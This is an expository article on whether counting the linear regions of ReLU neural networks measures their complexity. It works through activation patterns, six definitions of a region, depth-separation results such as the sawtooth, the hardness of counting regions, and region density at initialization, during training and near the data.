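# Whether the number of linear regions measures the behavioral complexity of a neural network

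## Activation patterns, linear regions and three meanings of complexity

An artificial neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph, passes them through layers of simple units and returns one or more numbers. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights and biases, until the outputs fit a set of examples. In a ReLU network, each hidden unit (a unit between the input and the output) computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and adds its bias. It outputs the result z if z is positive and 0 if it is not. This function, max(0, z), is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk, 2024) calls it the most widespread activation function in modern deep networks.

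Every ReLU network divides its input space into pieces and computes one affine function on each piece. An affine function has the form Wx + b, which gives a straight line with one input and a plane with two. Researchers have treated the number of pieces as a standard measure of a network's expressive power since 2014, as Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman recount in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025). The intuition is that a network with more pieces can solve more complicated problems. Critics respond that neighboring pieces are counted separately even when they compute almost the same function, so a network with many pieces may still behave fairly simply. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly due to researchers using the words "region" and "complexity" in different senses.

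### How a pattern of switches fixes an affine map

A ReLU unit is on when its sum is positive, and it then outputs that sum unchanged. Otherwise it is off and outputs 0. In either state the unit computes an affine function, and a composition of affine functions is affine, so the network's function can bend only where some unit changes state.

The list of which hidden units are on and which are off for a given input is the activation pattern of that input. The set of inputs that share one pattern is an activation region. Once the pattern is known, so is the affine function. For a network with two hidden layers, write W₁, W₂ and W₃ for the weight matrices and b₁, b₂ and b₃ for the biases. Let D₁ and D₂ be diagonal matrices with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off, so that multiplying by them sets the rows of inactive units to zero and leaves the other rows alone.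 Inside one activation region the output is then

f(x) = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁x + (W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + W₃D₂b₂ + b₃).

The matrix in front of x holds the slopes of the local affine map, and the bracket is its intercept. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues, 2020) derives the formula for any number of layers and uses it to build a software package that unpacks a trained network into a list of its local linear models.

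A first-layer unit changes state along a flat boundary, which is a point if there is one input, a line if there are two, and a hyperplane if there are more. The boundary of a unit in a later layer is flat within each region made by the earlier layers and folds where it crosses from one region to another. Each activation region is still convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as Hanin and Rolnick prove in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019). Every ReLU network computes a continuous piecewise linear function. Conversely, Arora, Basu and colleagues show in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (2016) that any such function with a single output can be computed by some ReLU network.

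This description is exact for ReLU networks and less exact for other networks. Balestriero and colleagues point out that it does not fully cover transformers, which contain such networks as building blocks, and that the theory needs a probabilistic extension to cover smooth activation functions.

### Three hidden units worked by hand

Take one input x, one hidden layer of three units and one output y:

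h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, 2x − 2), h₃ = max(0, 3 − x)

y = 1 + 2h₁ − 2h₂ + h₃

Each unit switches on or off where its sum crosses zero, so the breakpoints are at x = 0, x = 1 and x = 3. The first two units are on to the right of their breakpoints, and the third is on to the left of its breakpoint. Between 0 and 1, for example, the first and third units are on and the second is off, so y = 1 + 2x + (3 − x) = x + 4.

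| Inputs | Pattern (h₁, h₂, h₃) | Slope | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| x below 0 | off, off, on | −1 | 4 |
| 0 to 1 | on, off, on | 1 | 4 |
| 1 to 3 | on, on, on | −3 | 8 |
| x above 3 | on, on, off | −2 | 5 |

The matrix formula gives the same numbers. The input weights are 1, 2 and −1, the hidden biases are 0, −2 and 3, and the output weights are 2, −2 and 1. Setting the second unit's row to zero gives a slope of 2·1 + 1·(−1) = 1 and an intercept of 1 + 2·0 + 1·3 = 4.

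The three units could be on or off in eight combinations, but only four occur here. In general, a network with one input and one hidden layer of D units has at most D breakpoints and so at most D + 1 regions (Münchmeyer and Shiu, 2024, *Shallow Neural Network*, a university lecture that follows Simon Prince's textbook *Understanding Deep Learning*). The four slopes also depend on one another. The units add 2, −4 and −1 to the slope when they are on, and every slope in the table is a sum of some of these numbers. Neighboring pieces also have to meet (the two formulas that meet at x = 1 both give y = 5, and the two that meet at x = 3 both give y = −1). In larger networks the same constraint links a very large number of local maps, which is why Balestriero and colleagues describe the maps as highly coupled.

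### When two patterns give the same map

In the example each pattern has its own affine map. That need not happen. Consider two hidden units and the output

y = max(0, x) − max(0, −x).

For positive x the first unit is on, the second is off, and y = x. For negative x the states are reversed, and y = −(−x) = x again. The bend that one unit makes at zero cancels the bend that the other makes, and the network computes a single straight line. It has two activation regions and one linear region, where a linear region is a maximal connected set of inputs on which the network computes a single affine function. (At x = 0 exactly, both units are off. That is a third pattern, and it holds at one point.)

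Such exact cancellation requires special weights. A more common reason for activation regions to share a linear function is that every unit in a layer is off, as happens in a toy network from Sudjianto and colleagues. The network has two inputs, a first hidden layer of two units, and a second of four units, each with a bias of −0.3. Near the origin, the first layer's outputs are too small to overcome these biases, so the whole second layer is off and the network outputs its final bias. The first layer takes all four of its possible activation patterns around the origin, so four activation regions meet there and compute the same constant. The network has 22 activation regions in total, and merging these four leaves at most 19 linear regions.

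Hanin and Rolnick complain that the literature often conflates linear regions with activation regions. They prove that a network never has more linear regions than activation regions, because each linear region is, up to its boundary, a union of activation regions. They also prove that for generic weights most activation regions have different gradients, so the two counts are usually close. In that theorem, gradients are different if they are not exactly equal, so experiments are needed to measure how much neighboring maps differ in trained networks.

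### Six definitions of a region

The trouble with definitions goes further than this pair. Stargalla and colleagues find six in common use, no two of them equivalent:

| Name | What counts as one region |
|---|---|
| Activation region | All inputs with one activation pattern, even if they fill only a line or a point |
| Proper activation region | An activation region of full dimension |
| Convex region | One convex, full-dimensional piece, in a division of the input space that uses as few such pieces as possible |
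| Open connected region | A maximal open connected set on which the function is affine |
| Closed connected region | The same, with closed sets in place of open ones |
| Affine region | A maximal set on which the function is affine, connected or not |

For any given network, the count stays the same or falls with each step down the table. The first two definitions depend on how the network is built, while the other four depend only on the function it computes. The linear region defined above is the table's open connected region. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) makes the same choice, defining the number of pieces as the smallest number of connected open sets needed to split the function into linear pieces.

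A function can have more connected linear pieces than distinct affine maps. For example, a function that is zero except for one triangular bump has four connected pieces (zero, rising, falling and zero again) but three distinct affine maps, because the zero map occurs twice.

Once a function has two inputs, the number of regions can also depend on whether regions are defined as open or closed sets. *Bounds on the Number of Pieces in Continuous Piecewise Affine Functions* (Zanotti, 2025) gives the example min(y, g(x)), where g(x) equals −x up to x = 1, stays at −1 until x = 2, follows 3 − 2x until x = 3 and then equals −x again. The function equals −x on two separate areas, one left of x = 1 and one right of x = 3. It also equals −x along the segment from (1, −1) to (3, −3), which has no area. If regions are closed connected sets, the segment joins the two areas into one region, and the function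 has four. If regions are open sets, the two areas stay separate, and it has five. The function is a counterexample to a claim by Chen and colleagues (2022) that the boundary of one closed region never enters the interior of another.

Requiring the pieces to be convex increases their number further. *Linear-Size Neural Network Representation of Piecewise Affine Functions in $\mathbb{R}^2$* (Zanotti, 2025) gives an example of a function of two inputs with 7 distinct affine maps, 8 connected pieces and 10 convex pieces. Adding shifted copies of this function makes the gaps between these counts arbitrarily large. Zanotti doubts that either the number of distinct maps or the number of convex pieces is always an ideal measure of complexity. With $d$ inputs and $n$ distinct maps, the number of connected pieces grows at most like $n^{d+1}$, and Zanotti constructs functions that come close to that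 rate. Connected pieces can therefore far outnumber distinct maps when there are more than a few inputs.

Published counts are therefore comparable only when their definitions match. The two 2014 papers that made the count standard already differ, by Stargalla and colleagues' tally: Pascanu and colleagues counted open connected regions, Montúfar and colleagues closed ones. (Exact counting is also computationally hard under all six definitions.)

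### Surrogates and the three meanings of complexity

Much of the practical interest in the number of linear regions comes from people who want to replace a network with something they can read. A surrogate is a simpler, more readable model that stands in for a trained network. A global surrogate approximates the network everywhere, while a local one, such as the popular explanation methods LIME and SHAP produce, approximates it around a single input. Sudjianto and colleagues, some of whom worked at the bank Wells Fargo, are concerned with credit decisions in home lending, where both regulators and users want to know why a model gives the answer it does. They consider surrogate explanations not fully reliable, and cite an attack that prevents LIME and SHAP from revealing a model's bias.

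A surrogate that leaves out part of a network's behavior can mislead its reader about that part, while one that lists every local affine map is faithful but, for a network of any appreciable size, about as unreadable as the original. Sudjianto and colleagues seek a compromise by merging connected regions that have similar coefficients. How far such merging can go depends on how complex the network's behavior is, and "complexity" has at least three meanings here.

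Complexity can mean how elaborate a function an architecture, defined by its number of layers and units, could express with the best choice of weights. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, note that any architecture yields a single region if all its weights and biases are zero, while special weights in deep, narrow networks yield a number of regions exponential in the depth.

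Complexity can also mean how intricate a single trained function is, with the weights fixed after training. Hanin and Rolnick relate this to the first meaning with a sketch of three nested sets. The outermost contains every function the architecture can express, the middle one contains the functions that training can realistically reach, and the innermost contains the functions of networks with fresh random weights. They describe the sketch as informal, but it shows why the size of the outermost set isn't enough to determine where a particular trained network lies.

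Complexity can also mean how hard the network's function is to imitate. This depends on things outside the network: the error one will tolerate, the inputs on which the copy has to match, and the kind of model the copy can be. An exact copy made of connected affine pieces needs one piece for each linear region. An approximate copy may need fewer, though a theorem in *Mathematical theory of deep learning* limits the reduction when the target is a curved function, since accurate piecewise affine approximations of such functions need many pieces. Ba and Caruana, whom Hanin and Rolnick cite, observed that shallow networks can often learn to imitate deep ones, and therefore questioned how much of the extra expressive power of depth trained networks use.

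A measure can suit one of these meanings but not another, as the three-unit network above shows. Its architecture allows at most four linear regions, and with its original weights it has all four. Dividing the three output weights by 1,000 leaves the breakpoints at 0, 1 and 3 and shrinks the slopes to −0.001, 0.001, −0.003 and −0.002, so the function still has four linear regions. But between x = −1 and x = 4 its output now stays within 0.004 of 1, so a surrogate allowed an error of 0.01 on that interval needs only one piece, the constant 1. With the original weights, a surrogate with the same tolerance needs four pieces.

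## The case for counting regions: what an architecture can express

Researchers began counting linear regions to explain what a network gains from having many layers. They needed a quantity they could work out for any architecture before training. Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio (2013), in *On the number of response regions of deep feedforward networks*, chose the largest number of linear regions that the architecture can produce under any choice of weights. They start with a curved boundary between two classes. A ReLU network would need infinitely many flat pieces to trace the curve perfectly, but a real network has only finitely many. If training could find the best slope for every piece, the number of pieces would measure how closely the network can follow the curve. Because training may not find those slopes, they call the number of regions an upper bound on the model's flexibility.

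### One hidden layer: counting the cuts

In a network with d inputs and one hidden layer of n units, each unit changes state along one hyperplane. The maximum number of regions is therefore the largest number of pieces into which n hyperplanes can cut d-dimensional space.

A plane with no lines in it is one region. If we add a line to n existing ones, parallel to none of them and avoiding the points where they cross, it meets them at n separate points, which divide it into n + 1 pieces. Each piece splits one region in two, so the new line adds n + 1 regions. If every line is added this way, the number of regions goes 1, 2, 4, 7, 11 and so on, or 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 for n lines.

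The same step works in any dimension. Write r(n, d) for the maximum with n hyperplanes in d dimensions. The old hyperplanes cut a new one into at most r(n, d − 1) pieces, and each piece splits one region, so r(n + 1, d) = r(n, d) + r(n, d − 1). The solution is

$$r(n,d)=\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{n}{i}.$$

Pascanu and colleagues prove the planar case this way and take the general formula from a 1975 theorem by Zaslavsky. With one input, the formula gives the n + 1 regions of the previous section. For a fixed number of inputs d, it grows like n^d, so doubling the units of a wide two-input network roughly quadruples its maximum number of regions.

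### Several layers: folding the input space

A later layer can add far more regions, because the earlier layers can make it repeat its cuts in many places. Consider one input and a first layer of three units whose outputs the next layer combines as

z = max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 1) + 2·max(0, x − 2).

As x goes from 0 to 3, z rises from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 and rises to 1 again. The next layer receives only z, so its output is the same for any inputs in the three intervals that share a value of z. If its output bends at z = 0.4, the network's function bends at x = 0.4, 1.6 and 2.4. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) describes this as folding the input space. Whatever later layers compute on the folded space is repeated in every part of the input that was folded onto it.

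With d inputs, they divide the units of each layer into d groups and let each group fold one coordinate. A layer of n units then folds a grid of ⌊n/d⌋^d cubes onto a single cube (⌊ ⌋ means rounding down). Every hidden layer except the last folds, and the last cuts the remaining cube with hyperplanes. For L hidden layers with n₁, …, n_L units, each layer at least as wide as the input, this shows that the maximum number of regions is at least

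$$\left(\prod_{l=1}^{L-1}\left\lfloor \frac{n_l}{d}\right\rfloor^{d}\right)\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{n_L}{i}.$$

Here is what the two formulas give for networks with two inputs and one output:

| Hidden layers | Hidden units | Weights and biases | Maximum number of regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of 40 | 40 | 161 | 821 |
| One layer of 92 | 92 | 369 | 4,279 |
| Four layers of 10 | 40 | 371 | at least 875,000 |

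Each of the deep network's first three layers folds 25 squares onto one, and the last cuts that square into 56 pieces, giving 25³ × 56 = 875,000 regions. The deep network has more than twice as many weights as the shallow one with the same number of units, so the middle row shows a shallow network matched on weights instead. The deep network still has about 200 times as many regions. Montúfar and colleagues prove more generally that the maximum number of regions grows exponentially with the number of parameters in deep networks and only polynomially in shallow ones.

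They also trained two classifiers with 20 hidden units each, one with a single layer and one with two layers of ten. The deeper one followed the target boundary more closely, but this is only one example, and the argument depends on the theorems.

The folding formula is limited for large inputs because its folding factor stays at 1, meaning no folding, until a layer has at least twice as many units as the network has inputs. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, a layer needs at least 1,568 units to exceed that factor. Later work has tightened the bounds and extended them to other architectures. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), which also measures expressivity by the maximum number of regions, lists more than ten such papers.

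### The sawtooth, step by step

The best-known example of what depth can do needs only one input. The tent map m rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2, falls back to 0 as x goes from 1/2 to 1, and is 0 everywhere else. Three ReLU units compute it:

m(x) = max(0, 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − 1/2)).

On the first half of the interval, only the first inner unit is on, and the result is 2x. On the second half, both are on, and the result is 2x − 4x + 2 = 2 − 2x. Outside the interval, the outer unit returns 0. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, the map's inputs and outputs both lie between 0 and 1, so one module's output is a valid input for the next.

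Now feed the tent map into itself. While x goes from 0 to 1/2, the first tent's output runs through the whole range from 0 to 1, so the second tent draws its complete graph in half the width. While x goes from 1/2 to 1, the first output runs back from 1 to 0, and the second tent draws the mirror image. The result has two teeth, four pieces and slopes of 4 and −4. Each further tent does the same to the graph so far, doubling both the number of pieces and their steepness:

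| Tents composed | Units | Pieces between 0 and 1 | Slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | ±2 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | ±4 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | ±8 |
| k | 3k | 2^k | ±2^k |
| 10 | 30 | 1,024 | ±1,024 |

A network with one hidden layer needs at least 1,023 units to reproduce the last function exactly on this interval, one for each bend. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, uses a counting argument to prove that allowing an approximate copy doesn't greatly reduce the number of units needed.

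Take 2^k evenly spaced points, starting at 0, and label them alternately 0 and 1. The k-fold tent fits them perfectly because its values at these points alternate between 0 and 1. Take any function with t affine pieces, and let it predict the label 1 wherever its value is at least 1/2. Its prediction is constant on each of at most 2t intervals. Intervals that contain only one or two points account for at most 4t points. Every other interval contains at least three points with alternating labels, and a constant prediction gets at least a third of them wrong. The share of errors among the n = 2^k points is therefore at least (n − 4t)/(3n).

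For ten tents, n is 1,024. A network with one hidden layer of 100 units has at most 101 pieces, so it mislabels at least 20 percent of the points, while the 30-unit deep network mislabels none.

Extra layers help because they compose functions, while widening a layer adds functions together. Telgarsky shows that the sum of a function with *a* linear pieces and one with *b* pieces has at most *a* + *b* pieces, while their composition can have *ab*. It follows that a network with two layers of ReLU units needs more than 500,000 units in each layer to bring the error below one sixth on the tent map composed with itself 43 times, which a deep network computes with 129 units.

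Researchers call results of this kind depth separations. Telgarsky (2016) proves a more general one in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*. For every k, there is a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units whose output differs by at least 1/64, on average over the unit cube, from that of every ReLU network with at most k layers and 2^k units. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) compares the theorem to older results showing that shallow logic circuits need exponentially more gates to compute the same functions as certain deep ones.

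These theorems are the strongest support for counting regions, because here the count leads to a conclusion about approximation error, which one might care about independently. But the argument also needs the pieces to swing widely. Each piece of the sawtooth covers the full height between 0 and 1, so a function with few pieces has a large error on many of them. A function with equally many pieces but tiny bends would give no such guarantee.

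The sawtooth also depends on steep slopes. Telgarsky notes that an analysis based on the function's maximum slope, 2^k, can erase the benefit of depth. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) makes this precise by measuring a network by a norm that reflects the size of its weights, instead of by its number of units. The k-fold tent requires an exponentially large norm at every depth, so depth brings little or no advantage by that measure. Shrinking the tent to half its height or less shows why the slopes matter. Its output then stays within the rising half of the next tent, so composing the shrunken tents only rescales the original and adds no teeth.

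### A bound along any line

The folding construction shows how many regions a deep network can have. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, prove a limit in the other direction, for the pieces that a straight line through the input space can meet. If the hidden layers have n₁, …, n_L ReLU units, then every line segment meets at most

(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) ⋯ (n_L + 1)

affine pieces. The proof goes layer by layer. On a stretch of the line where the previous layer's outputs are affine, the sum inside each unit of the next layer is affine too, and so it crosses zero at most once. A layer of n units therefore cuts each existing stretch at most n times and leaves at most n + 1 stretches in its place. A single layer of 40 units allows at most 41 pieces along a line, and four layers of ten allow at most 11⁴ = 14,641.

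A corollary turns the bound into a minimum size. If a network reproduces a target with Q pieces exactly along some line, the product must be at least Q. For a given total number of units N, the product is largest when the layers are equally wide, which gives

N ≥ L(Q^(1/L) − 1).

For the sawtooth, this minimum is within a factor of two of what is achievable. The ten-fold tent has 1,024 pieces between 0 and 1, so the corollary requires at least 10 units in a network with ten hidden layers. On that interval the outer unit of each tent is unnecessary because its input is never negative, so ten layers of two units, or 20 units in total, are enough.

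Trained networks fall far short of it. Qi and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers of equal width to fit functions of one input with a known number of pieces. They tried widths from 2 to 64, with three random seeds per width, and counted a run as a success if its error never exceeded 0.02 on a fine grid.

| Pieces in the target | Units required by the corollary | Fewest units that succeeded |
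|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 108 |
| 8 | 3 | 150 |
| 12 | 4 | 138 |
| 16 | 5 | 144 |
| 24 | 6 | no success |
| 32 | 7 | no success |

For the four-piece target, the smallest successful network had 108 units, 54 times the 2 that the corollary requires. Qi and colleagues attribute the gap to optimization, and a network constructed by hand supports their explanation. One hidden layer of four units can compute any continuous four-piece function on the interval. One unit supplies the initial slope, and the other three supply the bends. Two more layers of one unit each can pass the result along if we first add a constant that keeps it positive. Six units in three layers are therefore enough, or 12 if the layers must be equally wide. The looseness of the bound accounts for the increase from 2 to at most 12, and training accounts for the rest. The same construction with layers of width 32 fits the 32-piece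 target exactly, yet training failed at every width up to 64.

The test does little to check the bound, which is already proved. Even the narrowest networks, with two units per layer, may have up to 3³ = 27 pieces, so only a success by one of these on the 32-piece target could have appeared to contradict it. The corollary is nearly useless for deciding how large a network to train, because it only rules out networks too small to represent the target and doesn't predict whether training will find the weights. The observed thresholds aren't a clean measure of difficulty either, since the eight-piece target needed more units than the 16-piece one.

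### What the count has in its favor

The region count is a whole number, and anyone using the same network and definition will get the same one. Measuring it requires no error tolerance or choice of norm, whereas a claim that two pieces are "almost the same" requires both. It also doesn't depend on units of measurement, because rescaling the inputs or the output doesn't change the count. For example, rescaling the output of the three-unit network in the previous section left its count unchanged.

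The region count is the minimum length of an exact surrogate that lists its connected affine pieces one by one. Stargalla and colleagues prove that a function's open connected regions form the smallest collection of open connected sets that covers the input space, up to boundaries, such that the function is affine on each set. Drawing the boundaries differently therefore cannot shorten the list.

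This lower bound applies only to descriptions that list every piece. Such a list needs 1,024 entries for the ten-fold tent between 0 and 1, but "apply the tent map ten times" describes the function completely. The count therefore overstates the description length needed when the pieces follow a pattern, and the folding constructions get their very large counts from patterns.

Pascanu and colleagues recognized this from the start and consider it a strength of deep networks. They argue that a deep network would "grossly overfit" if all its pieces were independent. Because the pieces share weights, the network can represent only a small family of structured functions that look complicated but have a compact description. In the four-layer network in the table above, 371 weights and biases determine all 875,000 affine maps, which have three coefficients each, or about 2.6 million in total.

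### From the best weights to one trained network

The maximum over all weights is only an upper bound on the number of regions in a particular trained network. Montúfar and colleagues argue that their construction doesn't rely on exceptional weight settings. Each linear region has positive volume, so sufficiently small changes to the weights can't remove any. A random draw of weights from a bounded range that contains the construction therefore has a positive chance of producing at least as many regions. They concede that this chance may be very small, and average counts at random initialization are far below the maximum. Qi and colleagues also found numbers far below their bound when they counted pieces along random lines through trained networks, so training doesn't close the gap.

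One could respond by counting the regions of the trained network directly, but this is hard in a precise sense. Stargalla and colleagues show how the difficulty depends on the number of hidden layers:

- With one hidden layer, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether the network has more than one region, under all six definitions. Finding the exact number is #P-hard under all six, which means that a fast method would also count the solutions of every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Whether a fast approximation exists is an open question.
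- With any fixed number of hidden layers from two upward, even deciding whether there is more than one region is NP-hard under the four definitions that depend only on the function. (Under the two activation-based definitions, that question remains easy.)
- With three or more hidden layers and n inputs, it is NP-hard under the same four definitions to guarantee an estimate within a factor smaller than 2^n + 1. For 20 inputs that is a factor of about a million. A somewhat weaker result covers two hidden layers.

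The proof for two layers translates a logical formula into a network. If no assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, the network outputs 0 everywhere and has a single region. If some assignment satisfies it, the output has a small bump near the corresponding input, so the network has more than one region. A fast test for a second region would therefore solve the satisfiability problem quickly, which nobody knows how to do in general. By the same idea, checking whether two networks compute the same function is coNP-complete for networks with two or more hidden layers, so verifying an exact copy is also hard in general.

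These are worst-case results, and regions may be easier to count in networks trained on real data. Stargalla and colleagues suggest looking for faster algorithms for such networks, since these networks seem to have fewer regions. They also warn that even relatively few regions can be hard to count, as in some of the networks they construct.

Regions can be counted exactly when the search is narrow enough. Along a line, a program can follow the cuts layer by layer, as in the proof of the line bound, and the work grows with the number of pieces it finds. Qi and colleagues also list every region inside a square or a cube for small networks with two or three inputs. For networks with hundreds of inputs, researchers must choose which part of the input space to examine.

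## The case for counting regions near typical data

The exponential counts in the previous section require carefully chosen weights, and they include regions in parts of the input space where real inputs never occur. Some researchers therefore count only the regions near inputs that resemble real data, in networks with typical weights.

The sawtooth network shows how much the number of linear pieces depends on the weights. When Hanin and Rolnick added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its weights and biases, most of its pieces disappeared, because small errors disrupt the repeated folding.

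### Along a line, regions grow with the number of units

In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick prove that at initialization, when the weights and biases are random and training has not begun, the average number of regions along a line segment is roughly proportional to the number of hidden units times the length of the segment. Adding layers increases this number only because it adds units.

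Their explanation is easiest to follow for a network with one input. Each breakpoint lies where some unit's weighted sum z(x) equals a threshold (the negative of the unit's bias). On a graph of z(x), the threshold is a horizontal line, and the unit switches each time the graph crosses it. A graph that wiggles within a narrow band could cross the threshold often, but only if the threshold happened to lie inside that band. Since the threshold is random, a unit is likely to switch many times only if its graph rises and falls repeatedly over a large vertical range, which takes steep slopes. Standard initialization keeps slopes moderate, so each unit adds only a few breakpoints per unit of length, regardless of its depth.

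The theorem requires the weights and biases to have a probability density, which rules out special choices such as setting every bias to exactly zero. For linear growth, the weights and biases must also be independent, and the average slopes of the units must be bounded. With the usual random weights, the bound on the slopes depends on the layer widths only through the sum 1/n₁ + … + 1/n_L. This sum is 0.02 for four layers of 200 units and 0.4 for four layers of ten, so the guarantee is better for wide networks than for deep, narrow ones.

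Region density also depends on the scale of the biases. Multiplying every bias by 10 stretches the pattern of regions by a factor of 10. The total number of regions stays the same, but a line crosses fewer of them per unit length. A region density therefore means little without knowing how large the biases were.

A corollary is that, at initialization, the average distance from a random input to the nearest region boundary is at least a constant divided by the number of hidden units. Hanin and Rolnick suggest this distance as a rough lower limit on how far an attacker must move an input to create an adversarial example, which is an input altered slightly so that the network misclassifies it. This assumes that the function changes little within a region, which is false where the affine piece is steep.

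### In d dimensions, regions grow like the d-th power

If a line meets about N boundaries per unit of length, one would expect a d-dimensional block to contain about N^d regions per unit of volume. Hanin and Rolnick prove an upper bound of this form in their second 2019 paper, the one on activation patterns. For networks with at least as many hidden units as inputs, the average number of activation regions per unit of volume, in any sufficiently large cube, is at most

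$$\frac{(TN)^d}{d!}.$$

The constant T depends on how steep the units' slopes can be and how concentrated the biases are. The theorem has four conditions:

- The weights have a joint probability density.
- Any group of biases has a density given all the weights and the other biases.
- The average size of every unit's gradient, and of each power of it, is bounded.
- The density of the biases is bounded.

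It also requires that no two connections share a weight, so it doesn't cover convolutional networks, though Hanin and Rolnick expect a similar result for them.

A second argument is that depth should make no difference to the average number of regions. With standard random weights, the gradients of the units have the same typical size in every layer, so a unit in the fourth layer should add about as many regions as one in the first. The total over the whole input space should then be about N^d/d!, the same as for a single wide layer. Of the two networks with two inputs and 40 hidden units in the previous section, the one with a single layer of 40 has 821 regions for almost any choice of weights. The one with four layers of ten can have at least 875,000 with the best weights, but by this argument it should average about 40²/2 = 800 with random ones. The argument assumes wide layers, so 800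 is only a rough guide for layers of ten. Hanin and Rolnick believe that depth still affects how much the count varies from one random draw to the next.

"Few" regions here means few compared with a count that is exponential in depth. The bound still grows very quickly with the input dimension. For 784-pixel images and a network with N units, where N is less than 784, the theorem gives only 2^N, the number of conceivable activation patterns. The bound is therefore of little use for estimating the total number of regions for images, and the informative measurements come from lines and planes in the input space.

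### What happens to the count during training

Hanin and Rolnick measured regions in small, fully connected networks, mostly trained on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. They also trained networks to memorize randomized labels, a task on which extra regions should help.

| Task | Where they counted | Expected number | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, several architectures | Lines through the origin and a training image | About N | Close to N at the start, then a small dip and a rebound |
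| MNIST, several architectures | Planes through the origin and two training images | About N²/2 | The same pattern |
| MNIST with some labels randomized, 96 units | Lines through the origin and a training image | About 96 | Slightly more regions when more labels were random |
| Random points in a plane with random labels, 96 units | The whole plane | About 4,608 | An increase by a small constant factor |

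In the last task, the number of regions rose with the amount of memorization until the task became too hard and training failed. Changing the learning rate or the initial scale of the weights didn't produce exponential growth either. In the MNIST networks, the average distance to the nearest boundary stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N throughout training. It grew at first and then shrank. Hanin and Rolnick speculate that networks first learn general patterns and later fit individual examples.

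The theorems apply to any random distribution of weights that meets their conditions, including the distribution after training. But Hanin and Rolnick acknowledge that nothing guarantees that the constants stay moderate during training. The conclusion that trained networks have about as many regions as untrained ones therefore depends more on these measurements, which come from small networks and simple tasks, than on the theorems. Hanin and Rolnick infer from this result that depth may help networks mainly by making them easier to train.

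Later work has made the theory at initialization more precise. *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs* (2025) studies the expected number of regions in networks with one input and one output, for which earlier work had bounds but no closed formula. *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* (2026) gives a formula for random Gaussian weights that accurately predicts how often units switch along segments between held-out data points. For trained weights, the paper reports only empirical findings.

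### Data that fill only a thin part of the space

The 2019 theorems average over a solid block of input space, but real images occupy very little of that block because most arrangements of pixels look like noise. Images of faces, for example, vary in a limited number of ways, such as pose, lighting and the shape of the nose, so researchers often model them as points on a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it.

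*Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning* (Tiwari and Konidaris, 2022) extends the theorems to data on a manifold. As the input moves along the manifold, only the part of a unit's gradient that points along the manifold can make the unit switch. The bound therefore uses the manifold's dimension instead of the input space's and includes a constant for the manifold's geometry.

In one experiment, networks with 26 hidden units learned to fit sine waves along two curves, a circle and a cusped curve called the tractrix. The number of regions stayed close to 26 on both curves, though it was somewhat higher on the tractrix throughout training. The number hardly changed when the circle was placed in spaces of higher dimension. This supports the view that the number of regions near the data depends on the dimension of the data, even when the input has many more coordinates.

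They then trained a network on MetFaces, a collection of faces from paintings, with random labels. They used an image generator to produce pairs of faces and 100 images leading from one face to the other. The density of regions was significantly lower along this path than along the straight line between the two faces, which passes through blends that don't look like real faces. The result comes from one collection of images and relies on the generator to trace the manifold, but it suggests that counting regions in an arbitrary part of input space can misrepresent the number near the data.

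Tiwari and Konidaris see the low density of regions near the data as a missed opportunity, and suggest concentrating regions there to make a network more expressive. *Region Seeding via Pre-Activation Regularization* (2026) proves that moving the units' switching boundaries close to data points increases the number of regions there, and proposes training objectives that move the boundaries this way. Other researchers welcome a lower density near the data, as discussed later with the experiments on robustness.

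### Local complexity, step by step

Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, combine both restrictions in one measure. They keep the weights of a particular trained network and measure the density of its region boundaries around its data. For a network with one output, the definition has four steps:

1. Add independent Gaussian noise, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, to the bias of every hidden unit.
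2. Draw a small ball around an input x and measure how much boundary lies inside it. With one input this is a number of points, with two inputs a length, and with three an area.
3. Average this amount over the noise, divide by the volume of the ball and let the ball shrink to a point. The limit f(x) is the density of boundaries at x.
4. Average f(x) over the distribution of the data. The result is the local complexity, LC.

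Without the noise, the density would be infinite on the boundaries and zero everywhere else. The noise spreads each boundary over the places it could occupy if the biases were slightly different. Patel and Montúfar argue that an average over such nearby networks is more meaningful than the exact number at one setting of the weights. In their tests, adding noise to the weights as well gave similar results.

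Their first theorem turns the definition into a sum over hidden units:

$$\mathrm{LC}=\sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[\,\|\nabla z_i(x)\|\;\rho_i(z_i(x))\;\mathbf{1}_i(x)\,\big].$$

Here z_i(x) is the weighted sum that unit i receives, excluding its bias, and ρ_i is the probability density of its noisy threshold. The last factor is 1 if the unit can affect the output at x through units that are on, and 0 otherwise. The average is over the data and the noise. A unit therefore contributes a lot if the data often bring its sum close to its threshold and the sum changes quickly as the input moves.

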